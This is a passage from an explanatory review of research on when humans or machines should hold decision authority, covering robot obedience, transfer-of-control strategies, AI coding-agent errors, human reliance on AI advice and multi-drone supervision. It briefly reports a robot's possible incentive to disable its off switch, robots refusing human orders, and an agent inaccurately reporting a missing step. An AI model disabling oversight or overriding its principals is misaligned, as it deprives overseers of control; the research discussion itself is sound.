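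In the numerical examples of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Adding more uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore cannot solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible.

The theorem assumes that the human knows the value of the robot's proposed action, which a distant supervisor often doesn't. The engineer knows that she wants the nut off and the flange intact, but she can still misjudge the value of the half turn because she may not know whether the thread has let go. The game supports letting her stop the arm when they disagree about the purpose of the job, but supports it much less when they disagree about the state of the thread. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note the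 reverse case, in which a robot knows its owner's preferences exactly but lacks some fact about the world that makes its plan disastrous.

Waiting also carries no penalty in the game. If pausing reduced the payoff by 2 in the example with a 20% error rate, waiting would be worth only 3.6, and the robot would do better to act at once. The game also makes the human's choice the robot's only source of information about her preferences. The researchers acknowledge that a robot with another source might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

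### When a robot should obey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and can refuse any of them. The human and the robot share the same goal, but only the human knows exactly what it is, and she sometimes gives an order that does not serve it. The robot treats each order as evidence of what she values, then either follows the order or takes the action that best fits its estimate of her preferences.

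The researchers measure the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage* as the extra value it produces compared with always obeying. They prove that a robot that correctly combines its prior beliefs with a person's orders never does worse on average than an obedient one. The two do equally well only if the person never gives a poor order. The robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying, and as it learns the person's preferences, it ends up following only the orders that call for the best available action. When the person is more erratic, the robot can eventually gain more, but it learns more slowly because the orders are poorer evidence of what the person wants.

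These proofs assume that the robot's model of what she might want includes everything she does want. Suppose the arm can turn the nut at low, medium or high speed, and its model assumes that she likes or dislikes a turn in proportion to its speed. Medium speed is then never the single best choice, whatever weight the model gives to speed. If she orders medium speed because an old seal tears at high speed and sticks at low speed, the arm will treat the order as a mistake and refuse it every time.

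Milli and colleagues ran simulations with 10 possible actions and 10 features that the human might care about. They found that leaving features out of the robot's model was more dangerous than adding irrelevant ones. A robot with missing features disobeyed more often than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still outperformed one that always obeyed.

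A robot can sometimes detect that its model of human preferences is missing something. Maximum likelihood, a standard way to estimate preferences, picks the ones that make the human's orders most probable. A single order is easy to explain, so a robot using this method should find preferences that fit almost any first order. In the simulations, the robot obeyed its first 10 orders and checked whether it would have chosen the same action based on each order alone. If the actions differed too often, the model was probably missing something, so the robot kept obeying. This improved its results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but that designers should make them err towards obedience for now.

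They tested the idea only in simulation, with a human whose mistakes followed a simple random pattern, and they acknowledge that real people do not err that way. The case for obedience also covers only what the human knows. A missing feature makes the arm's judgement of the engineer's aims unreliable, but it does not help her see the thread. If she and the arm disagree about the speed, the arm should probably obey, but its sensor reading is still evidence of whether the nut is loose.

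### Asking, waiting and buying time

Giving one party the final decision can fail if that party does not answer. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe this problem in software assistants that managed meetings for their research group at the University of Southern California. In an early version, each assistant learned from examples when to leave a decision to its user, then waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself, and one assistant then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

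They replaced the fixed rule with *transfer-of-control strategies*, which are sequences of moves planned in advance. In their notation, H(5)A means that the system asks the human, waits up to five minutes for an answer, and acts alone if none comes. A D stands for a move that gains time but has drawbacks, such as postponing the meeting. The best sequence depends on how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon the human may answer, how quickly the harm from waiting grows, and how serious the drawbacks of gaining time are.

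Suppose a stopped car needs a decision. Its own decision is worth 6, the supervisor's is worth 10, and she has a 50% chance of answering in any given minute. Waiting loses 1 in the first minute, 3 in the second and 9 in the third. The car can also pull into a lay-by once, which loses 0.5 but brings the loss for the next minute back down to 1.

| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 6 |
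| Ask, wait one minute, then act | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 7 |
| Ask, wait two minutes, then act | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 3) − 1 = 6.5 |
| Ask, wait one minute, pull in, wait another minute, then act | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 1.5) − 1 = 7.25 |

The car should ask, wait a minute, pull into the lay-by and ask for one more minute before acting. Without the lay-by, it should act after one minute, because a second minute adds a penalty of 3 and raises the expected quality of the decision by only 2. If the waiting penalty keeps tripling, the expected penalty of a plan to wait indefinitely grows without limit. If the supervisor is busy with other vehicles and has only a 10% chance of answering in any minute, asking for even one minute is worth 5.4, and the car should act at once. Her decisions are just as good when she is busy, but she is too unlikely to make one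 in time.

Scerri and colleagues found a similar pattern when they put estimates from their office into the model. For a small meeting whose user was at her desk, an assistant that acted alone scored 14.8, one that asked her and later took the decision back scored 41.9, and one that waited indefinitely scored −277. For a large meeting whose user was away from the department, asking first scored no better than acting alone. The assistant therefore had to change its strategy as people moved around.

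The assistants ran for about six months in 2000 and monitored nearly 700 meetings for up to ten users. About half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the assistants usually made at least half of those delays without asking. According to the researchers, the new version never repeated the old one's serious mistakes. Users could also forbid particular actions, and some barred their assistants from moving meetings to lunchtime. This was a long test with real users, but it was not a controlled comparison, and a bad decision usually wasted no more than an hour.

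Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, propose using such strategies to govern today's AI agents, which carry out long tasks with access to email, files and other tools. They warn that referring a decision to a person achieves little if they lack the time, context or expertise to make it, and that constant requests for approval become a burden. In the example above, a supervisor who answers promptly but without understanding the situation would lower the value of her decision from 10. If it fell below the car's 6, the car would have no reason to ask her.

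### Authority that moves during the task

Authority can also change hands during the work, under rules that designers set beforehand. In *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024) trained a software manager like the one in the driving simulation described earlier. This manager, however, leaves its chosen driver, human or autonomous, in charge until the car breaks a preset limit, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles. It then chooses again, and may keep the same driver. Because the manager is penalized for interventions, it learns to pick drivers who are unlikely to need another intervention. In some simulated driving tests, the team scored up to about 187% of the better driver's score alone, though the human driver was again only a model.

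A plan that relies on human overrides must also account for how likely the human is to make them. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models this likelihood as *p*, the probability that the human takes over when doing so would help but the machine has not asked for relief. The model assigns a penalty *h* to the attention and effort the human needs to take over, and a penalty *a* to the machine's part in an agreed handover. With the simplest form of these penalties, an override without the machine's agreement can be the best choice only if *p* is at least *h*/(*h* + *a*).

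In their test, *h* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.6. If *p* is 0.7, an override is best when human control would save between about 0.43 and 0.67. For larger savings, an agreed handover is better because it is certain to happen. If *p* is only 0.3, as it might be for a tired supervisor or one who trusts the machine too much, an unprompted override is never best. The machine should request a handover when it needs one, or the designers should make the supervisor more likely to act.

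Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method by simulating a small drone that had to descend to a set height within three seconds. Over 1,000 runs, its average penalty (lower is better) was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the simulated human flew throughout and 45.6 when the machine did. Those are improvements of 6% and 11%, but the paper's conclusion gives them as 35% and 47%, which contradicts its own results. A simpler rule that gave the human control whenever the drone strayed too far from its target did worst, at 55.3. The "human" was another control program with a scripted value of *p*, so the test provides little evidence about when real supervisors override or how well they fly afterwards.

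A machine's recent mistakes may also be a reason to move authority. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coding agent working on the Azure SDK for Java, a set of Microsoft software tools. The agent tried to open a script at the wrong location even though an earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected code that contained the step. A supervisor who notices the first error has to decide whether to take over, check the agent's later claims more closely or let it carry on.

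Who should have authority depends partly on whether one error makes another more likely. Yan and colleagues use a Hawkes process, a model in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. Suppose an agent normally makes 0.1 errors an hour, and each error adds 0.4 to that rate, an increase that halves every hour. Just after the second of two errors an hour apart, the rate is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4, or 0.7 errors an hour. After three hours without errors, it falls to about 0.18. The supervisor might take control after the second error and return it three hours later, even though the agent's long-run average error rate has hardly changed.

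Yan and colleagues looked for this clustering in records of real AI agents. They fitted their model to coding sessions from five software projects and tested it on 78 further sessions containing 52 incidents. Information about earlier incidents improved the model's predictions of later ones and helped predict failures in 950 runs of a separate benchmark. They call these analyses exploratory, and their labels for the coding errors are provisional. Clustering in such records doesn't prove that one error caused the next, since a hard task could produce several.

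The delegation policy itself was tested only in a simulator. A learning program used the history of incidents to choose how closely to check the work and how readily to transfer control. When the AI started in charge, the program scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout (higher is better). When the human started in charge, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for leaving the human in charge throughout. A version without the detailed incident history scored −97.2 from that second start, which was worse than leaving the human in charge.

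The best division of control depended heavily on the conditions. When the AI started in charge, the human held control 0.9% of the time if the tendency of errors to trigger others was half its normal strength, 46.4% at normal strength and 73.6% at 1.5 times normal strength. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 25% below normal to 25% above cut the human's share from 76.0% to 13.7%.

Yan and colleagues built their simulator so that human checking stops errors from spreading, and they assumed that the supervisor learns of every incident at once. A real supervisor may hear of an error only after others have followed it, and may be unable to stop them. The policy controls how likely a handover is at any moment but doesn't guarantee when it happens, so the researchers leave critical incidents to a separate, immediate override.

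## Experiments on accepting and overriding machine judgement

In most of the tests described so far, a scripted program played the human. Real people often misjudge how much their own information is worth, which affects when they defer. The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. They compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g*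 = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One of the pooled studies shows both patterns, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and reached 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and reached 90% with the AI.

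In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. If so, the supervisors with the most to gain from deferring are the worst at choosing when to do it. This is a hypothesis, because they compared different tasks and groups of people. Matching the better of the person or the AI alone is also a demanding standard, since a researcher can identify the better one after the experiment but a supervisor may not know which it is. Most of the experiments also measured average performance, which changes little when a person prevents a rare disaster.

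Those experiments mostly predate generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, and their October 2026 results cover 420 papers. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage by hand, and they warn that the AI agents may have missed or misread studies.

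The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided the work that way in advance. The better results fit Fitts's advice to assign each decision to whoever has the information for it, but Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

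### Merchants who could overrule an algorithm

Experienced employees often know things that the AI doesn't, unlike most laboratory participants. For *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha worked with an American retailer of car parts. The retailer's algorithm recommended removing underperforming products from its stores, but its merchants, who decide what the stores stock, rejected more than half of these recommendations. The retailer followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

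The recommendations that merchants rejected still went ahead in the other stores, so the researchers could compare the results. Overall, the overrides reduced profit by 5.77%. They raised profit by more than 23% on products new to the market but lowered it on mature and declining products, which made up most of the range.

New products have no sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but merchants can ask their suppliers. While cars are under warranty, dealerships replace parts with ones bought from the original manufacturers, so suppliers see demand before the retailer does. The researchers learned in interviews that merchants and suppliers often share this information. The experiment did not vary who had it, so the evidence for this explanation comes from the interviews and the pattern across products. If it is right, the merchants had valuable private information about a small part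 of the range but overrode the algorithm across much more of it.

In a later experiment at a spare parts chain, merchants changed the algorithm's demand forecast and let the algorithm decide the stock. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) found that this raised profit by 4.92% compared with full automation. It may be better to give a machine information it lacks than to replace its decision, but the two experiments differed in other ways, so comparing them does not prove this.

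Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's web appendix sets out when such a change improves a forecast. Let *ε* be the algorithm's error and *η* the merchant's change. The variance of the new error is

var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2cov(*ε*, *η*).

The second term is the noise the merchant adds. The third is negative if she tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Her changes reduce the variance only if the covariance is below −½var(*η*), so even a merchant with useful information can make forecasts worse. In this experiment, the changes added about 2,361 units of variance and removed about 4,130, a net reduction of roughly 1,770.

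The improvement was again uneven. Across 17,476 products and 24 merchants, the merchants' changes to the forecasts cut the average squared error by about 61% for new products and hardly at all for established ones. Among established products, merchants changed forecasts almost as often for low-margin products (79%) as for high-margin ones (82%), but the changes increased profit only in the high-margin group.

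Another experiment, reported in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, suggests why. Online participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time. Someone who always moves 30% of the way from the algorithm's prediction to her own moves too little when she alone knows that a promotion will double sales, and too far when she knows nothing that the algorithm doesn't. This habit increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

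Showing participants which factors the algorithm had used reduced error by 25%. In a further experiment, the researchers steered participants to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, rather than averaging, and this reduced error by 34%. A supervisor could do the same by starting from the local system's decision and changing it only for a reason the system could not have taken into account, such as a road closure missing from its map.

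### Separating bias from reasonable trust

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, and so to follow its mistakes or miss what it misses. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is still the better choice. To measure either, an experimenter has to show that the person relied on the machine more or less than the available evidence justified, not just that the outcome was bad.

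In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants judged possible cancer cases with help from an AI that was right in 12 of 15 cases (80%). They averaged 67% with its advice, better than they did alone but worse than the AI. Their accuracy rose on every case the AI got right and fell on every case it got wrong. This shows over-reliance on the AI in the three cases it got wrong, but anyone who could not tell those cases from the other twelve would have done best to follow it every time.

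Some experiments make reasonable trust look like bias. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins criticises an experiment in which the experimenters told workers that an AI was 85% accurate and gave them training examples consistent with that figure. The experimenters then reversed eight of the AI's predictions in the test, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. Suppose a worker is right 65% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and her errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI were 85% accurate, the odds that it was right when they disagreed would be about 3 to 1, so she should follow it. At its actual accuracy in the test, the odds are about 0.7 to 1, so following it is a mistake, but one she makes only because the experimenters misled her.

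A better test compares people's answers with the best use of the information they had. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran a paid online experiment in which participants judged whether statements were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true. When the model was confident, participants who saw its probability were less accurate than the model. The researchers attribute at least 7.7% of participants' wrong answers to mistakes in combining the AI's probabilities with their own judgement. Participants responded to the probabilities about as strongly as they should have, but deferred too little because they put too much weight on their own judgement.

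*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with radiologists in which extra contextual information improved performance, but AI predictions did not always do so. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, which is the correlation neglect described earlier.

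People are reluctant to follow other people too. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, analysed 13 experiments in which each player received a private clue and could learn from other players' choices. A player should abandon her own clue once it is more likely to be wrong than right, but the average player did so only when the odds that it was wrong passed 2 to 1. A supervisor with this habit would defer when the odds favoured the system by 4.75 to 1, as in the earlier street example. At 1.5 to 1 the supervisor would override the system, which would be a mistake if wrongly overriding and wrongly deferring were equally harmful. According to Weizsäcker's working paper, players earned only 53% of the possible payoff when following others was best, slightly more than if they had chosen at random. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on the 2010 paper, dispute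 his payoff estimates, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

Experimenters can isolate people's reaction to machines by attributing identical advice to a person or to a computer. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, describe a 1998 experiment of this kind. Participants working on logic problems agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system" than when it came from a human. In a follow-up, they kept this preference even after seeing the system make a mistake. Other studies, summarised in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), found that people relied less on algorithms after seeing errors. The evidence therefore does not support a general rule that people trust machines too much or too little.

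Relying less on a system after an error can also be sensible. Suppose a supervisor initially considers every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely. If the system's first nine answers are correct, her best estimate of its accuracy is 91%. If the tenth is wrong, her estimate falls to 83%, which could change who should decide. If the system had been right 950 times in 1,000, one more error would lower her estimate by only about 0.1 percentage points. An experiment on algorithm aversion should therefore compare how much trust people lose after an error with how much the error should matter, and check whether the person's alternative is any better.

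### More deference and better deference

Something that makes people accept more advice can improve their results without improving their judgement. Suppose a person and a machine disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the machine is right on 80. If the person accepts its answer 60% of the time, whether or not it is right, she gets 56 correct answers. If a new display leads her to accept it 90% of the time, she gets 74. She is no better at spotting the machine's errors, and she now accepts 18 of its wrong answers instead of 12. If the machine had been right on only 50 questions, she would have scored 50 with either display.

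*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) raised this problem about research on explanations. Most earlier studies had found that explaining an AI's advice improved results, but they usually used systems much more accurate than the participants. Its experiments instead used cases on which the AI and people were about equally accurate, so that accepting more advice would not automatically look like better judgement.

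The evidence that explanations help is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, they made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, advice with explanations improved on people working alone by more than advice without them did, but accepting an accurate AI's advice more often could produce the same gain. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared feature-based explanations, example-based explanations, both together and no explanation. Only high-ability participants who received no explanation outperformed both their own earlier answers and the AI, and the evidence for that was weak.

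Giving people more information about the task may help more than explaining the machine's answer. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024), both approaches improved team performance by similar amounts, but information about the state of the task reduced over-reliance more and gave participants a better understanding of the AI's limits. One likely reason is that they could check the advice against it. Participants who saw this information also took longer, which matters if a supervisor has only seconds to use a veto.

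Showing people an AI's confidence has a similarly mixed record. It had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the fact-checking experiment, seeing the AI's probability improved people's accuracy when they had to make every decision, and a simple three-level signal worked almost as well as the exact figure. But the best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases, where showing them the AI's probability added almost nothing. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) reports that the radiology researchers similarly recommended assigning most cases either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance, unless radiologists' mistakes in using the predictions could be corrected.

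People have less to add when the model is better. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in their calculations, the best policy still sent people some statements to check, but it was barely more accurate than full automation. This result concerns average accuracy on factual statements, so it is weak evidence about a supervisor who knows of an order or a hazard that the machine cannot detect.

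Advice can also work better when it is rarer. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested a system that advised people only when its assessment was likely to improve on their first judgement. People responded more to this advice than to constant advice, and their accuracy was comparable to the algorithm's. The researchers suspect people get used to constant advice and stop paying attention to it, but they did not test that explanation.

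Time pressure appears to increase deference. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites research by Snyder and colleagues which found that people relied more on algorithms when they had to decide quickly and when the algorithms were more accurate on average. Accuracy is a good reason to rely on an algorithm, but people who defer because they are rushed benefit only if it happens to be right. Heavy workload could also increase deference, and simulations with several unmanned aircraft test this more directly.

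Good advice may also make people work less hard. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes the business scholar Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 job applications. Mollick reports that recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a poorer AI or none. Participants in the fact-checking experiment also made less effort when the AI was confident, but this hardly affected the quality of their own judgements. People do seem to make less effort, but how much this harms their decisions may depend on how much the task rewards careful work.

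### When the machine has more information

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI judged the same photograph, review or statement. The AI may have interpreted it better, but it had not sensed anything that the person could not see. The seabed engineer's case is different because the arm has felt the resistance of the nut and she has not. The merchants and radiologists are also a poor guide to her case, because they had extra information themselves.

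The value of a machine's advice depends on what it adds to the person's own information. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measured how much information an AI's confidence contained beyond what people's own decisions reflected. Across four tasks, this amount predicted how much people improved with the AI's help. Experiments that show the person and the machine the same material may therefore understate what a supervisor could gain by deferring to a machine with its own sensors.

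Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), as described by Agarwal and colleagues, studied a case in which the AI had all of the person's information and more. People made better decisions when the AI simply recommended one of two actions than when they saw its full assessment, and letting the AI decide alone would have been better still. In the fact-checking experiment, where people had information to add, showing them the full assessment helped most. The best display therefore depends on whether the supervisor has useful information of her own. A supervisor with a wider view of the situation usually has some, even if the machine has far more information about the scene.

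In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) tested a way to give a supervisor information that only the operator has. An operator used a joystick to make a cursor follow one of three moving targets, and 10 participants tried to identify the target. In some trials they rested a hand on a second joystick that moved with the operator's. In others they could see the second joystick move but not touch it, and in the rest it stayed still. They identified the right target 88.3% of the time by touch, 84.7% by sight and 86.6% when the joystick stayed still. Only the difference between touch and sight was statistically significant, and the operator's own performance varied between conditions. Some participants said the sight of the moving joystick distracted them, so giving a supervisor more local information can fail if it competes with what she is already watching. Participants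 could not override anything, and a person played the part of the automation.

This imbalance of information also arises in the field, without an experimenter creating it. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes a 60-minute underground mission in which the robots analysed full-resolution images while their supervisor received compressed copies. The supervisor took control five times. One of these interventions, an attempt to drive a robot down the stairs beside a subway platform, failed. The mission was not repeated without the interventions, so we cannot tell whether the robots would have done better if left alone.

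A simulator can compare a mission's outcome with and without an operator's intervention. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) used a prerecorded simulation of a robot exploring a map, so every remote operator saw the same behaviour until they intervened. Each operator could intervene once per mission, and the researchers could then run the simulation forward to judge the effect. Also running it without the intervention would show which overrides had stopped a robot that was about to succeed.

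## Simulations and flight trials with unmanned aircraft

A ground operator with one unmanned aircraft can watch it throughout the flight. With five, she has to leave four alone while she attends to the fifth, so she accepts most of their decisions without checking them. Researchers have usually asked how many aircraft one person can handle, but the number she supervises also affects how much she defers to them.

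### Neglect time and service time

*Neglect time* is how long an aircraft can fly acceptably without attention, and *service time* is how long the operator takes to deal with it when it needs attention. If neglect time is 8 minutes and service time is 2, each aircraft needs the operator for 2 minutes in every 10, so one operator can handle at most five. Cutting service time to 1 minute raises the limit to nine, while cutting neglect time to 4 minutes instead lowers it to three.

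Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, asked five experienced military operators to compare each aircraft's health readings with a paper checklist, which took about 5 minutes per aircraft. At that rate, an operator with five aircraft would return to each only every 25 minutes, and a fault that appeared just after a check could go unnoticed for 20 minutes. With moderate automation, an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 aircraft but manage the missions and sensors of only three.

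The simple limit assumes that aircraft take turns. Suppose instead that each of the five calls for attention at random, after 8 minutes on average. While the operator spends 2 minutes on one aircraft, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the other four will call.

An operator's veto is also less effective when messages have to queue. The system in the earlier example had to wait 30 seconds for a veto before acting. If its message arrives just as the operator starts a 2-minute job on another aircraft, those 30 seconds will run out before she reads it. The system would have to wait two and a half minutes to give her the same 30 seconds to respond.

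### Plays, scripts and single commands

Delegation can shorten service time. US Army and NASA researchers tested this with Playbook, the interface described earlier, in which an operator calls a "play" and the automation works out the steps. They compared plays, shorter scripts and individual tools in a simulated attack on a target.

| Method | What the operator did |
|---|---|
| Tools | Armed the laser, aimed it at the target, sent the coordinates to an armed aircraft, switched to that aircraft, armed the missile and fired |
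| Scripts | Selected a script for the laser, switched aircraft, armed the weapons and fired |
| Plays | Selected "Prosecute Target" and fired |

With plays, operators reacted faster, reported less workload and scored more hits on a secondary task. Some of this advantage comes from the design, since a play needed two actions and the tools needed six. The comparison shows that delegation saves effort, but not that operators could tell a good plan from a bad one. With all three methods, the operator still decided whether to fire.

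The researchers then tested the idea outdoors at Fort Ord, California, in April 2009. One operator directed a real unmanned helicopter, a real ground robot and two simulated aircraft in an urban combat scenario, partly by voice. The helicopter and the robot worked together to deliver a load slung beneath the helicopter. This proof of concept showed that one person could direct such a mixed group, but it did not compare delegation with any alternative.

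At Fort Hunter Liggett in May 2011, the team flew an unmanned helicopter and a ScanEagle, a small fixed-wing drone, alongside two simulated aircraft. The team's plays covered scouting a route, supporting a convoy and helping troops under fire. The team also planned to collect data on the operator's performance and workload, but the comparison of plays, scripts and tools came from the simulator.

Giving automation more freedom does not always help. Porat and colleagues describe a 2002 simulation by Ruff and colleagues in which operators supervised several vehicles while looking for targets. Operators performed better when the automation proposed an action and waited for their consent than when it acted unless they objected or when they controlled everything by hand. In a later experiment by Cummings and colleagues, very frequent replanning by the software increased operators' workload and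 worsened the whole system's performance. Reviewing new plans too often can therefore take up the time that automated planning was meant to save.

### Handing over responsibility for separation

Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart, but under *delegated separation* they pass that responsibility to the pilot or remote operator. In limited delegation, the controller spots a conflict and chooses the solution, and the pilot carries it out. In extended delegation, the controller points out the conflict and the pilot solves it. In full delegation, the pilot finds and solves the conflict, and the controller mainly monitors. Airline crews could use similar arrangements to overtake another aircraft over the ocean or to keep a set distance behind one near an airport.

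*Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Delegation of Separation in NextGen Airspace* (Kenny, 2013) compared extended and full delegation. Thirteen pilots each flew a simulated drone through traffic in southern California in four half-hour runs, working with one of two retired controllers. In half the runs, the pilot's display warned of conflicts. Under full delegation, the controller took back responsibility only if a collision was imminent or the pilot asked for help.

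The rules required the drone to stay at least 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically from other aircraft. It came closer than this 12 times in 26 runs under extended delegation and 11 times in 26 under full delegation. Pilots felt less rushed under full delegation, rating time pressure at 3.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.8. They also found it easier to deal with the controller, as expected, since full delegation required no radio calls.

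Kenny describes the number of losses as low, but there were 23 in 26 hours of flying. However, the drone's routes were designed to make conflicts more likely by crossing streams of traffic. The similar totals don't show that delegation is as safe as ordinary control, because the controller didn't keep full responsibility for the drone in any of the runs. With so few pilots, the study could have missed even a fairly large difference between the two kinds of delegation.

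The claim that conflict warnings greatly improved pilots' awareness also needs checking. Kenny reports an average of 4.4 correct answers out of 6 with the warnings and 0.84 without them. The 0.84 figure varied so little between pilots that it may be a proportion rather than a count. If so, pilots answered 84% of questions correctly without warnings and 74% with them, which would reverse the finding.

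### Avoiding traffic with one, three or five aircraft

Monk, Rorie and colleagues, in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, tested NASA software that warns a remote pilot about nearby traffic. The software colours the headings and altitudes that would lead to a conflict and lets the pilot choose among the rest, whereas an airliner's collision-avoidance device tells its pilots to climb or descend. Experienced military drone pilots used the software while sending one, three and five simulated aircraft to circle a series of targets.

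| Average result | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted conflicts in which aircraft came too close | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Response to an urgent warning | 8.6 s | 10.1 s | 11.2 s |
| Time before ordering a return to course | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Time wasted circling a finished target | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Targets completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

The pilots avoided nearly every conflict, even with five aircraft. However, the sample is too small to establish that five aircraft are as safe as one, because the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 4% with one aircraft and 8% with five. Only one of the three failures came from a slow response. In the other two, the pilot avoided the traffic but then returned to course too soon.

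Adding aircraft hurt pilots' performance much more on tasks that had no alarm. The software warned pilots about a conflict but did not alert them when it was over, and they had to watch a timer to know when to leave a target. As they supervised more aircraft, they returned to these tasks later and later. A busy supervisor therefore looks mostly at what the system flags. This gives the system some influence over which of its decisions she reviews, and she may never learn of a fault it fails to detect.

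Queueing also delayed responses. When two aircraft had conflicts at once, pilots usually dealt first with the one already on their main display, in about 17 seconds. They took about 30 seconds to respond to the other, roughly twice as long as when it was the only aircraft with a conflict. Sometimes they did not notice the second conflict until it became urgent.

At that stage, an aircraft may be less than 25 seconds from coming too close to another. Kenny put the delay at 2 to 8 seconds for links from drones to their operators. If a message took 8 seconds each way and a pilot with five aircraft took the average 11 seconds to respond, the pilot's order would arrive after 27 seconds, too late to keep the aircraft apart. On such a link, the aircraft would need authority to avoid urgent conflicts itself. About 70% of the pilots in the simulation said they would be comfortable with this when a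 threat needed immediate action.

All the scripted conflicts would have brought aircraft too close together if the pilot had done nothing. Pilots who trusted the warnings were therefore right, but we cannot tell from the results whether they would have recognised a false one.

### An assistant for wildfire surveillance

Software can also help the supervisor decide where to look. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested an assistant that watched for risks and recommended plays. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. In some runs, one drone's battery drained unusually fast. In others, the weather reduced visibility for all four.

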